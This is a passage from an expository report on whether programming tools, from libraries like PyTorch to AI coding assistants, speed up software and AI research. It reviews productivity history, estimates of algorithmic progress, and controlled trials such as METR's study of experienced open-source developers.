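The last row multiplies the number of developers by the two rows above it. The inputs are round numbers, so the table is better read as a model than as a record of actual breakdowns. But it shows why large projects slow down. Everyone worked from the same code, so one person's mistake could hold up all the others. With seven times as many developers, each making twice as many mistakes that took twice as long to fix, the team could lose more than a working day of progress every day. A tool that helped each developer write code faster would have made this worse unless it also reduced mistakes or kept teams from blocking each other. Microsoft responded by giving teams their own branches.

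### Bigger software

Windows kept growing, and Windows Server 2003 had over 50 million lines of code, according to *Programming Windows*, a history of the system. Microsoft compiled all of them almost every day, which took 12 to 13 hours. The 1960s complaints that software was late, over budget and full of defects persisted into the 1990s. But Shapiro (1997), in *Splitting the Difference*, a history of software engineering, judged that these problems had become less frequent and less disastrous, especially considering how much larger and more ambitious software had become.

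Function points count extra features as output, so measured productivity would have risen if teams had used better tools to build more features per hour. The flat project records therefore cannot be fully explained by programmers speeding up and using the gain to build bigger software. Any real gain missing from these records must have gone into something they leave out.

Reused code is the most obvious candidate, because QSM counts only new and modified code. The average project of the 2010s had 67% less new and modified code than in the 1980s and 59% fewer function points, but effort fell by only about half. Going by these averages, teams delivered roughly a fifth fewer new function points per hour. They may still have delivered much more capable systems by assembling them from existing parts, but fewer and fewer teams tell QSM how much code they reuse, so nobody can say how much difference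 this made.

Companies also stopped writing many programs themselves. In 1960, a company that had spent $2 million on a computer might pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, buyers of $50,000 machines bought a packaged program and changed their procedures to fit it. Brooks reasoned that using *n* copies of a program multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. Most of this gain doesn't appear in project records. The records may even show a decline in productivity, because routine programs are the easiest to replace with packages and the remaining projects are likely to be harder.

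Some of the gain also went into quality. In QSM's data, the typical time between defects during a new system's first month rose from 3.5 days in the 1980s to 5.4 days in the most recent decade.

So the records understate how much more useful programmers' work became, though nobody knows by how much. They are a better guide to how long a team takes to build something new that it cannot buy or copy, and they show little sign that this sped up as much as single tasks did. Usefulness and building time both matter for a forecast. Someone in 1993 who expected better tools to bring a far more capable Windows by the end of the decade would have been right, but the tools did not allow a smaller team to build it.

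### The same argument about language models

James Bennett, a web developer, applies Brooks's argument to AI in *Let's talk about LLMs* (April 2026). He argues that language models mainly produce code faster, which reduces only accidental difficulty. He suspects that in many mature kinds of programming, removing all remaining accidental difficulty would not even double productivity. He also cites Brooks's advice that managers allow five-sixths of a schedule for things other than coding. On such a schedule, instant coding would make a project only 1.2x faster.

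His evidence includes a 2026 report from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams. Most teams saw little or no increase in overall throughput, and the success rate for merging changes into the main code fell to 70.8%, the lowest in over five years. One would expect this if faster coding moved the bottleneck to checking and integration. But comparing years cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in the teams or their projects.

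The argument holds for a tool that only writes code. Bennett accepts that a real silver bullet would have to reduce essential difficulty, though he sees no sign that the current kind of progress leads to one. But coding agents may already be starting to reduce that difficulty. An agent can propose a design, point out cases that the specification leaves open, test the result and revise it. Brooks dismissed the AI of his day because it could help programmers say things but not decide what to say, so his argument doesn't cover an agent that does some of the deciding.

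Faster coding can help even with the essential part. Brooks recommended quick prototypes because clients discover what they want by trying them. If an agent can build a prototype in an hour instead of a week, clients can reject several versions before a team commits to one.

Suppose that half of a project is accidental work, the other half is essential, and an agent does the accidental half 20 times faster. If the essential half takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1.9 times faster. If the essential half also goes twice as fast, the project goes 3.6 times faster. A tenfold gain would require the essential half to go almost seven times faster, and that half includes the time clients take to decide what they want and the time other organisations take to explain their rules.

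## Did earlier programming tools speed up AI research itself?

Between about 2007 and 2017, new software libraries came to supply much of the code that a machine-learning experiment needs, and online collections of trained models followed. These tools are the closest historical test of whether easier programming makes AI advance faster, because their users were AI researchers.

### What the libraries removed

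A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each weight, the training program needs a *gradient*, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Take a network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, that predicts p = b·tanh(a·x) from an input x, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the right answer is y, the error is E = (p − y)², and the gradients are:

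∂E/∂b = 2(p − y)·tanh(a·x)

∂E/∂a = 2(p − y)·b·(1 − tanh²(a·x))·x

Researchers used to derive such formulas by hand and code each one. They could check the code by changing each weight slightly and recomputing the error. Mistakes were easy to miss because a network with a slightly wrong gradient often still learns, but less well. Replacing tanh with another function meant redoing both formulas, and real networks had many more formulas than this.

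*Automatic differentiation* computes the gradients by recording each step in the calculation of the error, then applying the rules of calculus backwards through those steps. In PyTorch, a researcher writes one line for p and one for E, then calls `E.backward()` to get both gradients. To replace tanh with another function, the researcher changes one word.

The technique was decades old when Theano, a library from the University of Montreal, made it convenient for neural networks in the late 2000s. Theano also translated the calculation into graphics-processor code, which researchers had previously needed specialist skills to write. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch around the start of 2017. With Theano and early TensorFlow, users had to describe the whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch ran each line immediately, which made bugs easier to find.

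Like FORTRAN, these libraries removed clerical work. They must have made writing gradient code far faster, but nobody seems to have timed researchers with and without them. Researchers still had to choose what to try, wait for the network to train and make sense of the results.

Shared model repositories, such as Hugging Face, saved computing power as well as labour. A researcher could download a trained network and adapt it instead of training one from scratch. DistilBERT, a small language model, learned from the outputs of BERT, a larger model that Google had trained and published. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the computation.

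*Neural architecture search* automated part of the design by using a program to vary a network's structure, train the candidates and keep the best ones. Early searches saved researchers' time but used a great deal of computing power, because they trained thousands of networks. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a newer version by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose coding agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days. The agent found 20 changes that together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered automated search. He replied that the older method was useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

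### Measuring algorithmic progress

To tell whether such tools sped up AI research, we need to measure how fast the research was progressing. The usual measure is how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to a given level of performance. If last year's methods needed 300 units of computation and this year's need 100, algorithmic progress over the year was 3x.

Researchers estimate this in two main ways. Some pick a level of performance and plot the least computation that anyone has needed to reach it over time. Others fit an equation to many models at once, such as:

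C = k·log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the computation used to train it, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Algorithmic progress is the improvement that growth in computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. This measure of algorithmic progress includes the effects of better training data as well as better algorithms, and any errors in the estimates of computation.

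Because these rates compound, the effect of faster research on them is easy to misjudge. If methods normally improve 3x a year and AI research doubles its pace, a year brings two years' worth of progress, or 9x. An AI progress multiplier of 1.25x would raise the annual rate only from 3x to about 3.9x.

### The estimates

In an early estimate published in 2020, OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. The most efficient network in their series, Google's EfficientNet, was designed partly through neural architecture search. The 44-fold figure therefore includes some gains from automation, but it excludes the computation used for the search.

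For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. A recalculation with newer data gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x. This period overlaps with the image study's and the tasks differ, so the difference between the two rates is not evidence that progress accelerated.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a faster rate of about 6x a year. Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so the researchers put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using models that had taken several tests to link the results. They estimated k, the gain in score per unit of the natural log of computation, from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in each family used the same methods and differed only in the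 amount of computation. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b, the part of the score not explained by computation, rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, a year. But one Llama family alone gives 4x and another gives 20x, and the full uncertainty range is 1x to 50x.

Epoch AI's newsletter essay estimates the current rate at around 10x a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2x and 50x. None of the published estimates fully accounts for improvements in *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

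### Which innovations account for the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gain by measuring individual innovations. They trained small language models with individual innovations removed and measured how much more computation each model then needed. Most innovations reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9x gain, while multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. Brooks's 5x gain from high-level languages did not simply multiply with the gain from terminals either.

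The larger gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. One was the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It was 7.9x more efficient than the LSTM, the design it replaced, at one small scale and 29x more efficient at a somewhat larger one. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers split computation between making a model bigger and giving it more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, that methods had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. The two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

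The researchers extrapolated the results of the LSTM experiments to more than 100,000 times the computation those experiments used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had treated scale-dependent gains as negligible, so the two studies differ on the main source of progress.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress is a poor guide to how productive researchers were. If everyone had stopped inventing in 2018 and only trained bigger Transformers, the advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing with model size, and the standard method would have recorded this as algorithmic progress every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) makes this point with a similar hypothetical case. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with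 ordinary Transformers.

A company largely avoids the problem if it compares its new methods with those of a few months ago on models of about the current size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies do this, but they do not publish the comparisons.

Data is the other large contributor. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credited better data with most of the measured gain. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12x gain and better recipes 3.7x. Together they gave 15x over six years, or about 1.57x a year, far less than the product of the two. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may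 matter less for large models, which can absorb more mediocre text. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their experiment could not measure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | About 1.7x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | About 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
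| Ho and colleagues | Language models on 38 tests, to 2025 | About 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, rebuilt from separate innovations | About 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025, public recipes and data | About 1.6x |

The gains from software tools are hard to see in a breakdown of how much cheaper it has become to train a model like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Karpathy recently matched GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides that 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from code that makes fuller use of the machine. Libraries contribute directly only to the last of these. In one public contest to train a small model quickly, installing a newer version of PyTorch raised training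 speed by 9%. The breakdown doesn't separate out any help that libraries gave researchers in finding the other improvements.

### Did the rate rise when the tools arrived?

The published estimates show no rise that coincides with the libraries, but they could hardly have shown one. The image series starts in 2012, when Theano was already several years old, so there is no earlier period to compare. The language series spans the arrival of TensorFlow and PyTorch, but its equation assumes a constant rate of improvement. An uncertainty range of 1.5x to 64x is also too wide to distinguish 3x a year from 3.9x.

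Meanwhile, computation for notable models grew about 4.1x a year, by an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, and AI companies hired many more researchers. Both should speed up discovery even with the same tools, but discoveries may become harder as people use up the easy ones. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff and better libraries make each person 1.5 times as productive, so its research effort triples. If the next improvement takes three times as much effort as the last, the rate of progress stays the same, but without the libraries it would have fallen by a third.

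The leading models started improving faster in the spring of 2024. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year, or 1.95x. But their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time when they ran it on simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to about when companies began building *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. PyTorch had come out seven years earlier, so a new way of training models is a likelier cause than the library.

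The choice of measure matters too. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to reason. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the pace of progress on another measure almost doubled over the same period. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Loss falls with extra computation as well as better methods, so this is not a sevenfold rise in algorithmic progress.

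### The double-counting argument

In 2025 METR published a measure of AI progress based on how long tasks take a skilled person. The length of the tasks that the best models could complete with about 50% success had doubled roughly every seven months for several years. Forecasters soon began arguing about whether AI help with research would shorten that doubling time.

One participant in an online discussion of the results thought that adding such a bend would count productivity gains twice. Research engineers had told him that AI assistants already made them more than three times as fast. If so, rising productivity had been contributing to AI progress for about two years, and METR's trend already included it. The same reasoning applies to automatic differentiation and shared models. AI researchers' tools have always been improving, so the trend already includes the effect of those improvements.

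Others replied that the gain so far was too small to see. Several doubted the 3x figure, and one guessed that even if coding were three times as fast, algorithmic progress would speed up by only about 30%. The person who had reported the figure checked with an engineer, who confirmed it for writing code but said that waiting for experiments had become the bottleneck. A sceptic of the double-counting argument put the effect on AI progress in single-digit percentages. That is too small to tell from zero on the graph, though it could grow.

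Suppose that methods would improve 3x a year without AI help, and that AI makes research 2% faster in the first year, with the extra speed doubling every year after that:

| Year | AI progress multiplier | Improvement in methods that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02x | 3.1x |
| 3 | 1.08x | 3.3x |
| 5 | 1.32x | 4.3x |
| 7 | 2.28x | 12.2x |

Someone who extrapolated from the first three years would not have foreseen the seventh. The numbers are invented, and this result depends entirely on the assumption that the gain doubles each year. FORTRAN's gain, by contrast, came once, and programmers then had to wait for the next tool.

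Both sides are partly right. A trend already includes what past tools contributed, along with any growth in that contribution if successive tools kept raising productivity. A forecaster should therefore add only the amount by which AI's contribution will grow faster than that of earlier tools did. That amount could be zero, but a straight trend line up to 2025 could not show whether it is.

Evidence from 2026 favours the reply. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. It tentatively credited AI help with about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean an AI progress multiplier of roughly 1.8x. The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1x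 to 2.9x, and drops to 1.4x if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Even so, the record shows no comparable effect from the earlier libraries.

Theano and PyTorch may therefore have helped a great deal even though the rate of progress stayed steady in those years, if they offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But the steady rate is evidence against the idea that making research code much easier to write is enough to set off runaway progress. Writing gradient code went from a laborious derivation to a single command, yet AI research still depended on people to choose the experiments and on computers to run them.

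## What did the first controlled trials of AI coding assistants find?

Nobody seems to have timed researchers with and without PyTorch, but AI coding assistants were tested in randomised controlled trials almost from the start. The first trial tested Copilot, an assistant from GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. It ended in June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. Copilot suggested the next lines of a programmer's code or a whole function.

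### A web server in 71 minutes

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read requests supplied as text, rather than over a real network, and returned the right page or error code. Participants started from a skeleton program and could see the twelve tests their code had to pass. They earned $160 for finishing within half an hour, but $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

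Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161. That is 55.8% less time, or a task speedup of 2.3x (the paper calls this "55.8% faster"). Only 35 people in each group finished, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of 1.3x to 9x.

The task suited Copilot unusually well. It was a short, standard exercise, so the public code used to train Copilot probably included many similar servers. Participants didn't have to understand a large codebase or wait for colleagues. Also, three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

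Copilot users estimated afterwards that it had made them 35% more productive, on average. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped. The users' estimate may therefore reflect their expectations more than their experience.

### Three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of the coding assistant Copilot that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own staff in 2022 and 2023. The trials covered 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. The researchers counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before merging. Developers who took up Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests a week, an output multiplier of 1.26x.

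The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. The result was noisy even with thousands of developers because pull requests are infrequent. At Microsoft, developers completed none in 63% of weeks.

In Microsoft's trial, only 8.5% of the staff offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders eventually raised this to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial early soon afterwards because people in the control group wanted the tool too.

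The researchers therefore had to estimate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of offering it. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than those who were not. The figures imply that about 18% of those offered it were using it in a typical week. If the offer did nothing for people who ignored it, the whole gain came from that 18%, who must have completed about 22% more pull requests (3.9 divided by 0.18). Dividing by 0.18 also magnifies the error, so the 22% estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The headline estimate of 26% is more precise because it covers all three companies over a longer period and gives more weight to the weeks when the groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

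A fourth trial, also at Accenture, broke down when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate, a 39% fall in pull requests, was very uncertain. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved Copilot users' changes somewhat more often, but at Accenture, Copilot users' code compiled successfully 17% less often.

### Google's internal trial

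*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a mid-2024 trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on a task closer to ordinary company work. They had to add a message-logging service to ten files of unfamiliar C++ code, using Google's internal systems, and update the tests. Half of them could use three AI features that suggested code as they typed, adapted code they pasted in, and wrote code from plain-English instructions.

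The AI group took 96 minutes on average, and the other group took 114. The researchers' best estimate is that AI reduced the time by 21% (a task speedup of 1.27x). This effect is a little larger than the plain averages suggest because the researchers analysed the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of very slow people.

They also adjusted for seniority and daily coding hours. By chance, 44% of the AI group coded at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and people who coded that much were faster with or without AI. The gain was statistically significant before the adjustment but not after. The adjusted 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so AI probably helped, but the trial alone cannot rule out that it made no difference.

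### The cost to the next developer

The time an AI assistant saves could be lost later if other people find the resulting code harder to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 volunteers, nearly all professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a Java web application. The median time was 30.7% lower for those who used AI, but the researchers had put people who preferred working with AI in that group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

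In the second stage, a randomised trial, 75 new participants worked without AI to extend finished programs from the first stage. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. Neither this difference (p = 0.56) nor the difference in the quality of the final code was statistically significant.

This is mildly reassuring, but the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, and an extra 38 minutes would be a considerable delay. The researchers had wanted 128 people for this stage. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

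One change to a small application also cannot show what happens as AI-written code accumulates. Four of the AI users in the first stage added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Borg and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Output rose sharply, but so did code complexity and the number of warnings from automated checks.

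### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | A small web server from a skeleton | 2.3x task speedup | 1.3x to 9x |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Their normal jobs | 1.26x output multiplier | 1.06x to 1.46x |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | A change to unfamiliar company code | 1.27x task speedup | 0.97x to 1.67x |
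| Borg and colleagues, second stage | 75 developers, none using AI | Extending code written with or without AI | 37 minutes less for AI-assisted code | 90 minutes less to 38 more |

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every later study of a broader population reported a lower figure than the web-server trial. One likely reason is the difference in codebases. Someone starting a small program can accept a suggestion and run the tests, but Google's engineers first had to learn how the existing files worked and what the company's systems required. A tool that completes lines of code helps little with that.

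The trials also measured different things, coding speed for the freelancers and pull requests at the three companies. A pull request takes design, testing and discussion as well as coding, so by Amdahl's law the gain in pull requests should be smaller than the gain in coding speed. If Copilot made coding 2.3x as fast and changed nothing else, a developer who spent 37% of the week coding would get about 1.26x as much done. Both results could therefore be right, although their intervals are so wide that many other combinations would also fit.

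Experience may also matter, but the evidence is weaker. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimated gains of 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, for newer staff and 8% to 13% for longer-serving staff, but this difference could be due to chance. Paradis and colleagues suggest that senior engineers may gain more, but they found no clear difference (p = 0.71).

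### Adding the studies up

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 productivity studies, including METR's trial that found a slowdown, into one average. To put hours and counts of changes on one scale, it divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.58.

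If the standard deviation was about half the average time, as in Prechelt's data, an effect of 0.33 means about 16% less time, or a speedup of 1.2x. The same rough conversion gives 1.6x for the laboratory studies (0.73), 1.1x for the company studies (0.19) and no gain for the open-source studies (0.01). Neither of the last two effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The estimates vary widely, and almost all of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.47, which is larger than the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, AI would have slowed people down in about a quarter of settings like these. The studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest, though this gap could be due to chance.

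The choice of measure also affects the average. Maier and colleagues preferred to count *commits*, the smaller changes that developers save as they work, because outsiders can check them. Cui and colleagues found a 14% rise in commits, about half the rise in pull requests, so their trials show a smaller effect in the meta-analysis than in their own headline result.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, decided that the studies were too different to combine. Across 45 papers they counted 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes, and a typical study used about five. Some researchers timed tasks, while others asked people to estimate the percentage of time saved or say whether they agreed that AI made them faster. Someone who disagrees with that statement may mean that AI made no difference or that it slowed them down.

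Wittig and colleagues therefore counted only the direction of each result. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Surveys alone can give even more positive results. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 57 staff at a technology company reported a gain of at least 25%, which is about the average gain in the trials at Google and the three companies.

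Most of the measured gains from earlier programming tools were between 1.5x and 5x. The web-server result falls within that range, close to the 2x for scripting languages, but the results from companies fall below it. However, the programmers working without assistants in these trials already had high-level languages, libraries and web search, which made a large gain harder to achieve.

### A stage that has passed

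These trials tested assistants that coding agents have since overtaken, so their results don't show what AI can do now. Borg and colleagues divide the tools into three generations: code completion, chat assistants that write longer pieces of code, and coding agents. The trials at Google and the three companies mainly tested the first generation. Borg and colleagues' participants used tools from the first two generations in late 2024 and early 2025.

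Maier and colleagues found that their average stayed about the same as they added studies in order of publication, and they suggest that better models may not drive the gains. The data are a poor test of this because a running average responds slowly to change, and because seven of the nine studies whose underlying model they name used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, or an older model.

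## Why did one trial find that AI slowed experienced developers, and does that still hold?

In early 2025 METR tested newer AI tools with experienced developers working in large programs they knew well, and the developers got slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports how long 16 developers took on 246 tasks from open-source projects, whose code is public. The average project was about ten years old and had over 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 changes.

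Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split where possible into tasks of two hours or less. Before the tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, the developers forecast how long each would take with and without it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor with a chat and a coding agent, mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any corrections after a colleague's review. Because the task list was fixed beforehand, splitting the same work into more pieces with AI could not inflate the result, as it might in a trial that counts pull requests.

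The AI tasks took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly bigger. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this by fitting an equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the unexplained variation. For a task of a given size, e^β is the ratio of the time it takes with AI to the time it takes without. The estimated ratio was 1.19, meaning tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

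Hardly anyone expected the slowdown. METR had also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. None of the machine-learning experts predicted that AI would slow the developers down.

| | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 1.6x |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.6x |
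| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.3x |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

### What happened on the AI tasks

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They treat this evidence as suggestive because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. On a task that took 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, those two activities would take about 15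 minutes, not counting time spent writing prompts. To avoid slowing developers down, AI had to save at least that much time on coding and reading, and for these developers it usually did not.

Developers did not use much of the code they checked. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and often read, tested or tried to repair a change before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the work and solved it by hand. The code they kept also took time to check and fix. Three-quarters of them read every line, and more than half said they often had to make major changes.

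AI also had less to add when developers knew the code well. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they were experts or needed no reference material. In contrast, one developer using a feature of the version control system Git for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. Long-standing contributors also know undocumented details, such as which odd-looking line keeps old data working. The AI lacked that knowledge, and in large projects it sometimes changed the wrong part of the code.

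The last of the five explanations is that developers thought AI was helping. They could have stopped using it if they had known it was slowing them down. Its use was optional, and they did not use it on about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed and the recordings were usable.

### Two participants' accounts

One participant is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates most of a web browser in about a million lines of code. He did 19 tasks at weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI. When Cursor's agent wrote tests, it kept breaking the project's conventions, although the neighbouring folders contained many examples. He had to check its work and reword his instructions until it produced three or four good tests in a row. Eventually it made mistakes again, and he had to start a new session.

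The models were also worse than he expected at turning web standards into code. One of Google's Gemini models kept adding a numbered constant for a new styling rule because older rules had one, though the standard doesn't define one for the new rule.

He found it more fun to have the agent do repetitive work than to do it himself, but doubts that it was faster. On the tasks without AI, he sat down and coded, and didn't get distracted because the screen recorder was running. He had little experience with agents, but they were easy to learn, so he doesn't think inexperience explains much. If he wanted to be as fast as possible, he would write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks and run an agent on each at the same time, so that a stuck agent would not hold him up. In the trial, he worked on one task at a time.

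A second participant, who works on the code for the discussion site LessWrong, blames distraction for part of the lost time. While an AI was running, this developer would open social media and stay there long after the AI had finished, though less often during the trial than in ordinary work. The developer also spent time repeatedly correcting the same small violations of coding conventions, which stored instructions could have prevented. This developer's result was compatible with anything from AI tripling the time to AI cutting it by 40%, so the trial provides very little evidence about any one person.

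### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, though that matters less because each of them worked both with and without AI. The interval still comes within two percentage points of zero, and a trial with another 16 developers might have produced a different result.

Becker and colleagues also checked whether flaws in the trial could have produced the slowdown. It remained in every check:

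| Possible problem | Check | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their times | Use the length of the screen recordings | 25%, against 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| Developers abandoned some tasks | Count only people who finished all of theirs | 21% |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Count only people who used similar editors for both kinds of task | 24% |
| Some tasks had not yet been through review | Add an hour of corrections to one kind of task or the other | 14% to 23% |

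The pay in METR's trial probably doesn't explain the slowdown. METR paid developers $150 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly on every task, but it is hard to see why they would have slowed down more on the tasks where AI was allowed.

Lack of practice is a more serious objection, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Those who had used it were slowed about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. But the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, so the skill may take longer to learn than the trial lasted. One person is weak evidence, however, and long use of AI may also make someone slower without it.

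Becker and colleagues agree that the setting was unusual. They do not claim that AI slowed most developers in early 2025, and they think it may well have helped people who were starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code.

An outside reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates how much the result might differ in other trials. METR's interval covers only chance variation within its own trial. A single trial cannot show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis estimates this using figures from collections of medical and economic experiments. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that AI slows people down on average across trials like METR's is 66% to 79%. With the figures from economics, the average effect could range from 55% less time to 193% more.

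That range is so wide mainly because of the borrowed figures, and trials of AI tools might vary less than economic experiments do. But the studies in the meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues also varied a great deal, so a slowdown for experts working in their own code doesn't contradict the 2.3x speedup for freelancers building a small web server.

### The second trial

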